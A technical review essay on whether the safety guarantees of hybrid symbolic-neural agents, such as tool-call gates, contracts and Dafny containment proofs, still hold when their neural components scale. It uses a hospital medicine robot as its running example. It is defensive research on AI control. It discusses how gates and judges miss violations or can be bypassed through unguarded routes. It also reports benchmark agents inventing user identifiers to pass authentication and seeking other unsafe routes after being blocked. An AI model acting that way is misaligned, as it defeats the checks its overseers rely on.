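# Which Safety Properties of Hybrid Symbolic-Neural Agents Hold When the Neural Components Scale

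## Hybrid agents and what it means for a guarantee to survive scaling

A hybrid agent is a computer system, sometimes a robot, in which neural and symbolic components share the work of perceiving, deciding and acting. The neural component is the learned part, such as a language model, a vision network or a motion policy. The symbolic component applies stated rules to explicit symbols. It may be a route planner, a rule system, or a checker that inspects commands before they run. Much of the research on such combinations is called neurosymbolic AI.

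One reason to keep a symbolic part is that it may allow verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that Marie Farrell and three colleagues organised, describes a trade-off in which symbolic approaches are often easier to inspect and verify, while learned ones typically scale better. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues go further and claim that sound symbolic reasoning inside a learning system allows verifiable constraints on its outputs, because explicit structures have a definite meaning that a program can check. In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, a network proposes proof steps and the proof checker Lean tests them, so Lean rejects a faulty proof however the network arrived at it. Chiatti, Cochez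 and colleagues also cite a result that semantic memory systems inevitably suffer interference and false recall, and infer that symbolic assurance will remain essential. This argument is weaker, because a result about memory doesn't settle what anyone can prove about a network.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues make a more limited claim in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026, from a workshop of the French research organisation CNRS). They write that a symbolic layer can check, repair or reject a proposed action, but that its guarantees are relative to a formal specification and to assumptions about perception and the environment. They list the question of when guarantees on individual components extend to the complete system as an open research problem.

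That problem gets harder when one component keeps changing. A hospital might replace its robot's language model twice a year and keep the same command checker for ten years. A guarantee *transfers* if it still holds after engineers scale the neural component.

### A hospital delivery robot

One example of a hybrid agent would be a robot that carries medicines around a hospital. A nurse says, "Bring the antibiotics for bed twelve." A language model turns the sentence into a request. A vision network turns camera images into statements such as "corridor 3 occupied", which the robot stores as beliefs. A planner computes a route. The robot calls a software tool that unlocks one drawer of the medicine cabinet, and then a motion controller drives the robot to the ward. The hospital wants the drawer to open only for a valid prescription, the robot never to hit anyone, and the antibiotics to arrive.

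### Three architectures

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), researchers including Rao and Georgeff formalised it, and their work led to the AgentSpeak family of programming languages and its implementation, Jason. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) models a robot as having current beliefs, goals, and a library of plan templates, each with a trigger and a context condition. When an event matches a plan's trigger and the context condition follows from the robot's beliefs, the robot adopts the plan as an intention.

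The agent repeats this in a cycle. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026), the program first drops goals that it has already achieved. It then selects an event, collects the plans whose trigger matches, keeps those whose context condition holds, and picks one. Finally, it executes one step of an intention and starts again. For the robot, the nurse's request is the event. "Deliver by lift" and "deliver by ramp" both match it, but if the robot believes that the lift is broken, only the ramp plan remains. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, stresses that a BDI agent commits to an intention while its conditions hold and doesn't replan at every disturbance, which makes it more predictable.

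Neural components usually enter this cycle through the beliefs, but they can also do part of the reasoning. *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes NatBDI, a system in which developers write plans in a controlled natural language and a language-inference model judges whether a plan's condition follows from the beliefs. The cycle has the same steps, but one of its logical tests now depends on a learned model that can be wrong.

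Soar, an older design, runs on productions, which are rules with a precondition and an action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Newell and Simon's thermostat, which turns off the furnace if it is on and the temperature is above 72 degrees. Soar keeps its rules in long-term memory, and its working memory holds recent perceptions, goals and intermediate results. In each cycle it matches the rules against working memory, uses the matching ones to propose and rank actions, selects the best action, and applies it through further rules. If no action is valid or several tie, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse. The delivery robot would create such a subgoal if two corridors were equally good.

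Soar can also write new productions into its own memory, "effectively updating its source code", as Sumers and colleagues put it. A proof about Soar's rules therefore covers only the rules that existed at the time of the proof. Sumers and colleagues also describe a language model as a probabilistic production system that, given a text X, assigns a probability to each continuation Y and samples one. But nobody can read a language model's billions of parameters the way people can read Soar's rules.

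The newest of the three architectures puts a language model in a loop. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, divide the loop into planning, memory, tools and control flow, and write one complete run as a sequence (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ) of actions a and observations o. The model may plan step by step by itself, or it may work with a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to the goal. The planner is given each action's preconditions and effects. In the hospital, the language model would translate the nurse's sentence into the goal "antibiotics at bed 12", the planner would return the steps, and the loop would carry them out as tool calls. Nowaczyk's design also has a component called a "planner", but it is often a generative model, and a separate gateway does the symbolic work of checking the arguments and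 preconditions of each call.

### Safety, liveness and specifications

A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the standard definition. Let P be the set of acceptable infinite sequences of actions. P is a safety property if every sequence x outside P has a finite opening part that no continuation can repair:

∃n ∀y: x≤ₙ y ∉ P

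"Never unlock a drawer without a valid prescription" is a safety property because the violation is complete as soon as the agent unlocks a drawer without one, and the log is enough to prove it.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. "The antibiotics arrive" is one, and no finite log can refute it because they may still be on their way. Ray's example is a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A check that acts before an irreversible payment can't enforce this rule without also blocking payments that would have been confirmed. The rule that every unlocking is eventually followed by a locking is also a liveness property. Adding a 60-second deadline makes this rule a safety property, but a checker that can only block commands still can't make the lock close.

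A robot that never leaves its charger breaks none of the rules about drawers and collisions, so safety is easy to achieve if the robot doesn't have to do anything useful. But standing still is not always safe. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* uses the term "passive safety" for systems that remain safe if they do nothing, and a robot parked beside an open medicine drawer does not have this property.

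The *specification* is the formal statement of what the agent must or must not do. *Soteria* (2026) writes specifications for language-model agents as logical formulas over traces, which are lists of tool calls with their arguments and results. For the cabinet, such a formula might read: for every call i that unlocks drawer d for patient p, there is an earlier call j that checked the prescription for d and p and returned "valid". A check from last month satisfies this formula, so a proof that the robot obeys it could be correct even if the robot relies on an outdated check. Checking each call separately can also miss whether the whole task is safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that most existing systems verify the safety of single actions, and finds none that reliably connects this to the safety of the whole task at scale.

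### Contracts and the trusted base

An *assume-guarantee contract* states that a component ensures G if its surroundings satisfy A. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, a contract is the pair (A, G), and a run satisfies it if A ⇒ G holds for that run. For the robot's vision network, A might be that the lights are on and the lens is clean, and G that every person within five metres appears in the robot's beliefs within 0.2 seconds. The motion controller's contract assumes working brakes and timely beliefs about people, and it guarantees no collision while the robot moves. The vision network's guarantee supplies the controller's assumption about timely beliefs.

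Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that engineers who update a learned component need not verify the complete system again if they can show that the new component meets the same contracts and interface obligations, and that the translation of its outputs into symbols still preserves what later reasoning needs. This is hopeful for scaling, but much depends on how strong the evidence is. For a large vision network, it will often be a test result, and Zheng and colleagues say that contracts written at such an interface record expectations and are not formal guarantees on their own.

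A contract can also have a high probability of holding even if its guarantee often fails when its assumption is true. *ScenicProver* measures the probability that A ⇒ G is true, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee, so every run in which A is false counts as satisfying the contract. Suppose the corridor lights are on in one run out of ten, and the vision network detects everyone in half of those runs. A contract that assumes the lights are on and guarantees that everyone is detected then holds in 95% of runs, because the 90% with the lights off all count. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses the more informative probability of G given A, which is 50% in this example.

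An assumption can also be so narrow that a correct proof is misleading. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives an example from ordinary software, where language-model agents write machine-checked proofs about small test programs that call a library. Such a proof can establish that the test program never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. But if the test program reads only once from a handle, the proof doesn't rule out a memory error in the library that any legitimate user can trigger by reading twice from the same handle.

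The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the proof doesn't check. For the drawer rule, it includes the checker's compiler, the electronic lock's driver, the prescription database and the specification. Zheng and colleagues argue that a neural model can stay outside the trusted base if small, trustworthy checkers validate every output that the system accepts. However, *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a checked step "does not supply a legitimate specification" or establish the premises about the environment on which it rests.

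### Four things called scaling

Claims that a guarantee survives scaling are hard to compare, because the word covers at least four changes.

The mildest form of scaling replaces a network with a more accurate one that has the same inputs and outputs. A new vision network might miss one person in 10,000 where the old one missed one in 1,000. A collision guarantee that assumes the old miss rate may still fail, because the rate is an average, and a network can improve on average while getting worse at detecting people in wheelchairs.

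A successor may also behave differently without being better or worse on any single measure. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) analyses skills, the packages of instructions and code that language-model agents load for particular jobs. Its formal guarantee covers a skill's code, configuration and metadata, but not how a model interprets the instructions, because that may vary between model versions. If told to use the nearest cabinet, one model might pick the cabinet nearest to the robot and its successor the one nearest to the patient.

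Scaling can also mean giving an agent more tools and actions. Chiatti and colleagues report that unstable tool selection and brittle interfaces limit reliability, especially as tools grow in number and variety. For proofs by exhaustive search, the number of cases is easy to calculate. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) checks every sequence of K tool calls that an agent could make with a declared set D of capabilities, plus one symbol for anything undeclared, which gives (|D| + 1)ᴷ sequences. Ten capabilities and eight calls give about 214 million sequences, which a computer can enumerate. Twenty capabilities and eight calls give about 38 billion.

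The number of possible call sequences grows exponentially with the length of a run. Ten capabilities and sixteen calls give about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ sequences, far too many to list. A proof by induction avoids listing them by showing that every permitted step from a safe state leads to another safe state, so it holds for runs of any length. Statistical guarantees weaken as runs get longer. If the robot misreads its surroundings once in a thousand steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one misreading in 150 steps is about 14%. Upreti and colleagues cite TRIP-Bench, a benchmark whose runs can exceed 150 tool calls, where success was at most 50% on the easy tasks and below 10% on the hard subsets. Those scores measure task success, and newer models may do better, but the results are consistent with errors accumulating over long runs.

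### Which assumptions mention the neural component

Any of the robot's guarantees has the form "if A, then G", and it helps to split A by subject:

A(environment) ∧ A(symbolic) ∧ A(neural) ⇒ G

For the collision guarantee, the environment clause might be that nobody runs at the robot faster than three metres per second. The symbolic clause would be that the controller's code matches its model, and the neural clause would be that the vision network detects people in time. Whether the guarantee transfers then depends on which clauses of A involve the neural component and whether the scaled component still satisfies them.

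*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) sorts existing methods into three groups, which fill in the neural clause differently. The first verifies the network together with a model of its sensor, which ties the clause to one set of weights. The second uses a contract, so the clause covers only the behaviour that the rest of the system needs. The third uses a probabilistic abstraction, a table derived from data that assigns to each state of the system a distribution over the network's outputs.

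A more radical option is to leave the neural clause empty. An *unconstrained-output proof* lets the neural component output any value that its interface permits. Verification tools have a command for this, "havoc". As *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a standard format for software-verification tasks, defines it, havoc overwrites a variable with an arbitrary fresh value, and the verifier has to consider every possibility. In the robot's program, it takes the place of the call to the language model:

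```
havoc call              (instead of: call := model(request))
if call is unlock(d, p) and not authorised(d, p):
    call := do_nothing
execute(call)
```

The proof goes by cases. If the call is an unauthorised unlocking, the program replaces it and the drawer stays shut. An authorised unlocking is allowed. Any other call has no effect on the drawers, assuming that no other tool can open them. These cases cover every possible model output, so the proof holds for today's model, its successor and a malicious one. Metere reasons in this way when he treats the language model as an adversary restrained only by its typed interface. Ray calls a checker sound only if the executed actions are safe for every possible stream of proposals.

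The guarantee can still depend on the neural component through other clauses. The proviso that no other tool opens a drawer doesn't mention the model, yet a new maintenance tool that can write to the lock controller makes it false. The "authorised" test involves no learned judgement if it looks up a prescription in a database, but if it relies on a camera to recognise a nurse, the vision network is back in A. Even a database lookup can go wrong when the model supplies the key. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that, on τ-Bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, models invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after a block. The robot's program should therefore take the nurse's number from the badge reader.

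This kind of proof cannot establish liveness if progress depends on the model, because havoc permits the model to output "do nothing" at every step, forever. It can show that the antibiotics arrive only if some symbolic component can finish the delivery alone. Metere accordingly names the model's freedom to refuse to act as the one thing his three layers of verification do not cover.

### Four possible outcomes

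When engineers scale the neural component, there are four possible outcomes for a guarantee. The outcome depends on both the guarantee and the kind of scaling. For example, the same drawer rule can survive a new language model but fail with a new tool.

**The guarantee holds unchanged** when its proof has no neural clause and the change leaves the other clauses true. For example, the drawer rule still holds when the hospital swaps language models but keeps the same tools, checker and badge reader.

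The collision guarantee depends on an assumed miss rate. The proof that derives the collision risk from that rate stays valid when the network scales, but the rate itself was the old network's. Engineers have to measure the new network's miss rate under the conditions in which the robot will work, and if it is higher than the assumed rate, the guarantee no longer holds.

**The guarantee needs a new proof** when the maintenance tool reaches the lock controller, or when a Soar-like robot writes itself a rule. A run of sixteen calls also needs one if the exhaustive search covered only runs of up to eight. The work involved varies widely. It may only require rerunning an automatic tool, but for the seL4 operating-system kernel, which *Pre-QED* mentions, the original proof effort may have taken some twenty person-years.

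**It is beyond current proof methods.** "The robot brings what the nurse meant" can't be proved because nobody has a formula for what she meant that a checker could compare with the delivery. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives a similar example of a property that is difficult even to define, that a robot should be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate. A larger model may well do better at both, and tests can show the improvement, but there is no proof that either the smaller or the larger model meets these requirements.

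## Gates that check each tool call

A gate is a symbolic check that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed tool call before the call takes effect. The short program that replaced an unauthorised unlock call with `do_nothing` was a very simple gate. A gate's guarantee is among the most likely of a hybrid agent's guarantees to still hold when the language model is replaced, because the gate can decide without using the model. But a gate that blocks every call prevents the agent from delivering the antibiotics as well as from doing harm, so engineers also have to measure how much work the agent still finishes.

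### One call, step by step

Suppose the hospital robot's language model outputs a request to unlock the medicine cabinet. The runtime, the program that connects the model to its tools, parses this text into a tool name and arguments, such as unlock(cabinet 4). Before the tool runs, the gate looks up the facts its rules need, such as whether cabinet 4 is in service, and reads its record of the calls that have already taken effect. It then checks whether adding the new call to that record would break a rule. If not, the runtime executes the call and the gate updates its record. Otherwise, the gate blocks the call, usually with an error message to the model, or replaces it with another call.

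Take the rule "no cabinet unlock before a staff badge check". A gate can enforce it with a small automaton, a machine that is always in one of a few states and moves between them according to a table:

| Current state | Badge check succeeds | Unlock cabinet | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No badge | Badge seen | Violation | No badge |
| Badge seen | Badge seen | Badge seen | Badge seen |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

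The automaton starts in "No badge". If the model proposes an unlock, the table leads to "Violation", so the gate blocks the call. Because the cabinet was not unlocked, the automaton stays in "No badge". The model then requests a badge check. When the reader returns a valid staff number, the automaton moves to "Badge seen", and the gate allows a second unlock request. Only the reader's result can trigger this move, so it makes no difference if the model writes that it has done a check.

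Under the rule as written, one badge check in the morning permits unlocking all day. The prescription formula that accepted an outdated check has the same weakness. Returning the automaton to "No badge" after every unlock fixes the badge rule.

Many policies also involve data. A limit of ten doses per patient per day needs a counter for each patient, and nobody can list every patient in advance. Ray therefore uses automata with registers, which store values such as a cabinet number, and with a separate counter for each key, such as a patient or the recipient of a payment. A gate can easily run such a policy one call at a time, but analysing the policy beforehand can be much harder. If a policy language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it forbids anything at all. The question is decidable if counters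 only go up and rules compare each one only with fixed numbers, as in the dose limit with one counter per patient and day.

When a gate replaces a call, the replacement has to obey the rules too. *SEVerA* (2026) wraps each model call in a sampler that rejects outputs until one satisfies a formal contract, and uses a verified fallback if none does. The contract holds for any input and any setting of the model's parameters, so retraining the model can't break it. In tests that included τ²-bench, a successor to τ-Bench, the system had no violations and completed tasks better than unconstrained agents.

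### Which policies a gate can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterises which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. According to Basin's (2012) summary, only safety properties can be enforced this way. Under such a policy, the sequence of actions is enough to decide whether the program complied, and every opening part of a compliant sequence also complies. The badge rule meets both conditions.

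A gate can't enforce every safety property, though. Basin's refinement of Schneider's theory separates actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time, so a gate can't enforce the 60-second deadline for relocking a drawer.

Ray adapts the theory to tool calls, which are often irreversible, and asks for two things at once. The gate must be sound, so that no stream of proposals leads to a violation, and *transparent*, which means that it never blocks or alters anything in a sequence of proposals that complies with the policy. Soundness alone is cheap, because a gate that blocks every call is sound for any safety property that some behaviour satisfies. Ray's Theorem 1 states that a gate can be both sound and transparent for such a policy P if and only if

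- P is a safety property, and
- the gate's automaton can recognise the good prefixes of P, meaning the finite sequences that some continuation could still make compliant.

The "if" direction generalises the badge gate: run the automaton and block exactly those calls that would take it into a violation.

For the other direction, suppose that P is not a safety property. Then some forbidden infinite sequence x never passes a point of no return, so every opening part of x is also the opening part of some permitted sequence. Suppose the model proposes the actions of x one by one. At each step, the actions so far also begin a permitted sequence, so a transparent gate must let the next one through whenever it continues such a sequence, as every action of x does. The gate therefore allows the whole of x, which P forbids, so it isn't sound. Ray shows that random decisions don't get around this argument,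 and neither does permission to substitute other actions.

His Proposition 1 applies the argument to the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent attempts a payment, the gate cannot distinguish a run in which the agent will later confirm it from one in which the agent will do nothing more. The gate must therefore either risk an unconfirmed payment or interfere with a run that might have satisfied the rule.

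An older and more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton, can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. This works only for actions that can be delayed, such as a bank payment. A robot can't wait to unlock the cabinet until the nurse confirms that she took the medicine out. If the confirmation can come first, the simplest fix is to change the rule to "no payment before a confirmation", which is a safety property.

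Theorem 1 also assumes that the gate gets correct answers to every yes-or-no question in the policy. A staff database can answer whether a badge number is valid. But one of Ray's example policies forbids emailing private personal data to unapproved recipients, and deciding whether a text contains such data takes a learned judge, which makes mistakes. The guarantee then becomes statistical and depends on a neural component again. If the judge misses each violation independently with probability β, the chance that at least one of H violating proposals gets through is

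1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

With a miss rate of 1% and 50 violating proposals, this is about 39%.

Lowering the miss rate can make a gate block more acceptable instructions. Ray scored 23 language-model judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations. When he set each judge's threshold to keep misses below 5%, every judge blocked everything. At a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the acceptable instructions. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with judge size, although the sample was too small to rule out a benefit from size. So a bigger judge can't be assumed to be better, and a gate that relies on one needs new measurements after every upgrade.

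### A proof that covers every model output

For policies that need no learned judge, an unconstrained-output proof can cover a complete agent framework, the software that turns a model's outputs into actions. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, carried out such a proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In their program, the language model is a method without a body. Simplified, it looks like this:

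```
method GetActionFromLLM(state) returns (action: Action)
```

Dafny has no code to analyse, so it treats the result like a havoc variable, which can hold any value of type Action. For the hospital robot, the possible actions might be "check badge", "unlock cabinet n", "drive to room r" and "stop".

The proof uses an abstract model M, which briefly describes how a safe framework behaves, and a concrete model I, which describes how the actual framework operates. In both models, an action a takes the framework from a state s to a state s′ and may emit an event e to the outside world. A rejected action emits an event with no effect. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) determines which steps are acceptable. For the badge rule, Π is false whenever e unlocks a cabinet and s contains no successful badge check.

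The theorem has two premises. One is that every step of M satisfies M's policy, whatever actions arrive. The other is that I *refines* M, which requires three things:

1. The starting states of I and M match.
2. Whenever their current states match and I takes a step on some action, M can take a step on the same action that leads to a matching state and emits a corresponding event.
3. If M's step satisfies its policy, then the matching step of I satisfies the concrete policy.

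Now take any run of I, with any sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The starting states match, and each step of I has a matching step in M on the same action. By induction, the entire run has a counterpart in M. Every step of the counterpart satisfies M's policy, so every step of the original run satisfies the concrete one:

for every action sequence and every i: Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

This theorem doesn't depend on the model's weights, training or goals. The model affects only the sequence of actions, and the theorem covers every sequence, including any that a more capable model might choose. The guarantee therefore still holds for a new language model and, because the proof is by induction, for longer runs.

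Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework whose interface has four kinds of action. The policy permits file reads only inside a chosen folder, allows only approved tools, and limits the number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Whether checking stays practical for interfaces with dozens of actions is an open engineering question.

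The trusted base includes the policy itself, the definitions of which states and events match, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the language model's output to the framework. It excludes the language model and its prompts and training. The theorem is only about the concrete model, and no formal proof connects that model to the running Python program where concurrency, timing or hardware matter. The policy may also fail to capture what its author meant, even if it is enforced correctly. The proof cannot establish properties of content, such as whether the robot's message to a nurse is true, because it treats the message as just another value.

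### Effects outside the interface

The theorem applies to a real robot only under an assumption like the one in the drawer proof, that no other tool opens a drawer. Moon and Varshney call the general form of this assumption *effect exclusivity*. It requires that every external effect available to the agent pass through the typed interface and appear in the proof as an event.

If engineers add a new tool to the Action type, the set of possible actions changes and they have to run the proof again. Dafny will reject the proof if the tool makes a violation possible. If they connect the tool to the agent by some other route, the old proof still passes but no longer covers everything the agent can do. This is more dangerous because nothing visibly fails.

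A tool that goes through the interface can also be too broad for the guarantee to mean much. If one of the permitted actions is "run this shell command", enforcing a policy about cabinets would require predicting what an arbitrary program will do. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend narrow interfaces and place most of the responsibility on their designers.

In practice, agents often acquire new actions. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that sends tool calls through permission checks, but it claims no formal guarantees. The threats it lists include plugins, skills, protocol servers and sub-agents that give an agent more actions than its user expected. The layers beneath the checks can also fail. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, and advise running a verified framework inside a sandbox.

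Moon and Varshney argue that the assumption doesn't weaken as models become more capable, because it concerns ordinary software. Their argument is only partly convincing. Whether an unguarded route exists does depend on the software, but a more capable agent is probably more likely to find and use it. A route that never mattered with an old model could therefore matter a great deal with its successor. The theorem needs no new proof after a model upgrade, but it would still be sensible to search again for unguarded routes.

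### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls, on both small and frontier models. One of its rules for an online shop lets the agent read an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer, and only if that customer owns the order. The gate checks ownership by reading the shop's database directly.

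Agent-C translates the rules into a logical formula Ψ and the calls so far, together with the proposed one, into a second formula. The automatic solver Z3 then checks whether both can be true together. If they can, some compliant continuation exists and the call runs. Otherwise, including when the solver gives no answer, the call doesn't run. For open-weight models, Agent-C can then return to the start of the call and sample a different one from the model's distribution. For commercial models, it prompts the model again, because providers don't expose the necessary probabilities. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error message, which the model receives at its next turn.

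The rule language also includes "after" rules, such as that the agent must close every file it opens. By Theorem 1, no gate, including Agent-C, can fully enforce such a rule. Agent-C allows the agent to open a file because the agent may still close it later. If the model tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C ends the run with an error status. Agent-C's theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without this status.

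Kamath and colleagues tested the system on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-Bench. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which a simulated customer pursues a forbidden goal. Across all 199 tasks, the gate raised the share of runs that conformed to the policy from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Three open-weight Qwen3 models averaged 37.79% without a gate and 100% with one.

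The 100% follows from the design. The gate refuses every call that breaks the formal rules, and conformance is the share of runs that obey the rules, so a lower score would mainly have pointed to a bug. The empirical finding is the effect on *utility*, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. That could have gone up or down:

| Model | Retail, no gate | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no gate | Airline, Agent-C |
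|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.5% | 52.8% | 14.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Utility rose in all ten comparisons, by 18 to 35 percentage points for the Qwen3 models and by 1.5 to 5 points for the two commercial ones. Some of the gain comes from how utility is defined, since a task finished by breaking a rule doesn't count, and the ungated Qwen3 models broke rules in most of their ordinary runs. The comparison between small and large models is also confounded by resampling, which only the Qwen3 models used. When Kamath and colleagues switched Qwen3-8B to the prompting method they used for commercial models, its retail utility fell from 42.1% to 36.5%.

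Without the gate, the larger models followed the rules much more often on ordinary tasks, but this pattern did not hold on the adversarial retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest utility of the five models but followed the rules in only 23.5% of those tasks, compared with 52.9% for Qwen3-8B. These estimates are rough because there were only 17 tasks, but they are a good reason to keep the gate even when a new model performs its tasks better.

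Kamath and colleagues also ran two other guardrails on the Qwen3 models. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, reached 73.8% conformance on average, and AgentSpec, which applies symbolic rules, reached 82.3%. A symbolic gate can enforce only what its rule language can express, and AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the state of the tools, such as who owns an order, so it couldn't enforce some parts of the policy.

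### Do gates stop agents from finishing?

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how gates affect task completion. Nguyen, in *VerAct*, reports 80.1% success with no violations over 28,080 episodes, using four language models and a symbolic verifier. When the language models verified their own actions instead, performance fell by 41%, largely because of arithmetic errors and confusion about time. The 80.1% figure pools all four models, so it doesn't show whether stronger models did better.

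Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, explain how blocking an action can help an agent succeed. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the cancellation tool will cancel a booking even if the airline's policy forbids it. No error appears, but the final database is wrong and the task counts as failed. 78% of the failures observed with the small model gpt-4o-mini were silent in this way. Four gates written in ordinary code raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs with new seeds gave almost the same gain. The stronger gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result is less certain because it comes from only one set of runs and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points.

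The gates varied widely in quality. In an audit of the rejections, the cancellation gate had blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage gate had blocked 42, including 40 legitimate calls that it should have allowed. Because the gates are deterministic, they apply a badly written rule as reliably as a good one. In the retail domain, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls, adding gates made no clear difference.

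Reddy and colleagues also made their gates "fail open", so a call goes through if the gate's code crashes. This is understandable in an experiment about task success, but an unconstrained-output proof would not work for this design unless someone could show that no model output can crash the gate.

*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) reports a similar benefit from a gate that checks each action against rules in the logic language Prolog. The gate lets the action proceed, asks the user for confirmation, or blocks it with corrective feedback. On 144 tasks, failures fell from 77% to 39%, and the average quality of completed work rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. RefineAct derives its own rules, and its 39% failure rate is far above the zero violations in the other studies.

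In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from tests on τ-Bench. Their verifier caught up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, yet the agents completed at most 5.3% of tasks safely, and less than 5% in most settings. Verification also increased tokens per episode by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

This result is poor evidence that gates stop agents from working. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B, with a different prompt, so it wasn't symbolic. It also wasn't a sound gate, because if it rejected three proposals in a row, the system executed the last one anyway. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of episodes, so it hardly affected the results. Most importantly, agents without a verifier safely completed only 0% to 2.6% of tasks, so the verifier had very few safe successes to prevent. The agents finished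 up to 29% of tasks, and in most settings nearly all of those successes involved a violation, with or without the verifier.

There is also reason to doubt the 94% figure, which is for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. An audit of that model's retail logs found a data-integrity violation, such as an identifier with no basis in earlier tool results, in 93.7% of episodes. A third of the audited episodes ran without a verifier, but even if all of them contained a violation, at least nine in ten of the episodes with a verifier did too. The verifier presumably missed most of the violations the audit counted. Sah and colleagues suggest a symbolic remedy, a gate that rejects any identifier that no earlier tool call has returned.

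### Does model strength explain the difference?

Model size can't be the main reason for the gap between these studies, although a stronger model ought to be better at working out why a call was blocked and finding another route. With Agent-C, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 completed 42% of retail tasks within the rules, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B completed at most 0.6% with Sah and colleagues' verifiers. The results also differed without a gate, when Qwen3-8B scored 11.3% and GPT-OSS-20B scored zero. Different audits, simulated customers and limits on conversation length probably account for much of this.

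The fairest comparison comes from Reddy and colleagues, who ran the same four gates on a weaker model, gpt-4o-mini, and a stronger one, gpt-5.2. The gates blocked at least one call in 83 of 250 runs with gpt-4o-mini and 43 of 250 with gpt-5.2. On the tasks where a gate fired, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% for gpt-4o-mini and from 33.3% to 66.7% for gpt-5.2, so the stronger model appears to have made better use of the refusals. Part of the improvement may come from the error messages, which specified the rule the model had broken.

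Even so, a model may not recover after a gate blocks its call. In one task, the same gate correctly blocked gpt-4o-mini's calls every time, and the model failed all five attempts.

### Why blocking changes later proposals

A model acts differently after a gate blocks one of its calls, so developers can't predict the effect of a gate from logs of an agent that ran without one. Ray proves this with two hypothetical systems that each take two steps. Without a gate, both propose a violation with probability q in the first step and always make a harmless proposal in the second. They differ only after a block, when system A makes a harmless second proposal and system B proposes a new violation with probability p.

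Suppose that the gate's judge gives every proposal the same score, so the gate can't tell good from bad, and that no violation may get through. The gate has to block the first step in both systems. In A it can then allow the second step, but in B it has to block that as well. The expected number of harmless calls that it blocks is

A: 1 − q
B: (1 − q) + (1 − p)

The ungated logs of A and B are identical, so analyzing them cannot show which of the two losses applies.

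Ray also measured the effect with a 7-billion-parameter agent that faced hijacking attempts, using 949 episodes for each version of the gate. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it intervened in 78% of cases and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the gate intervened in only 12% of cases and task success was almost unchanged at 24.3%, but the fall in successful attacks, to 3.2%, was not statistically significant.

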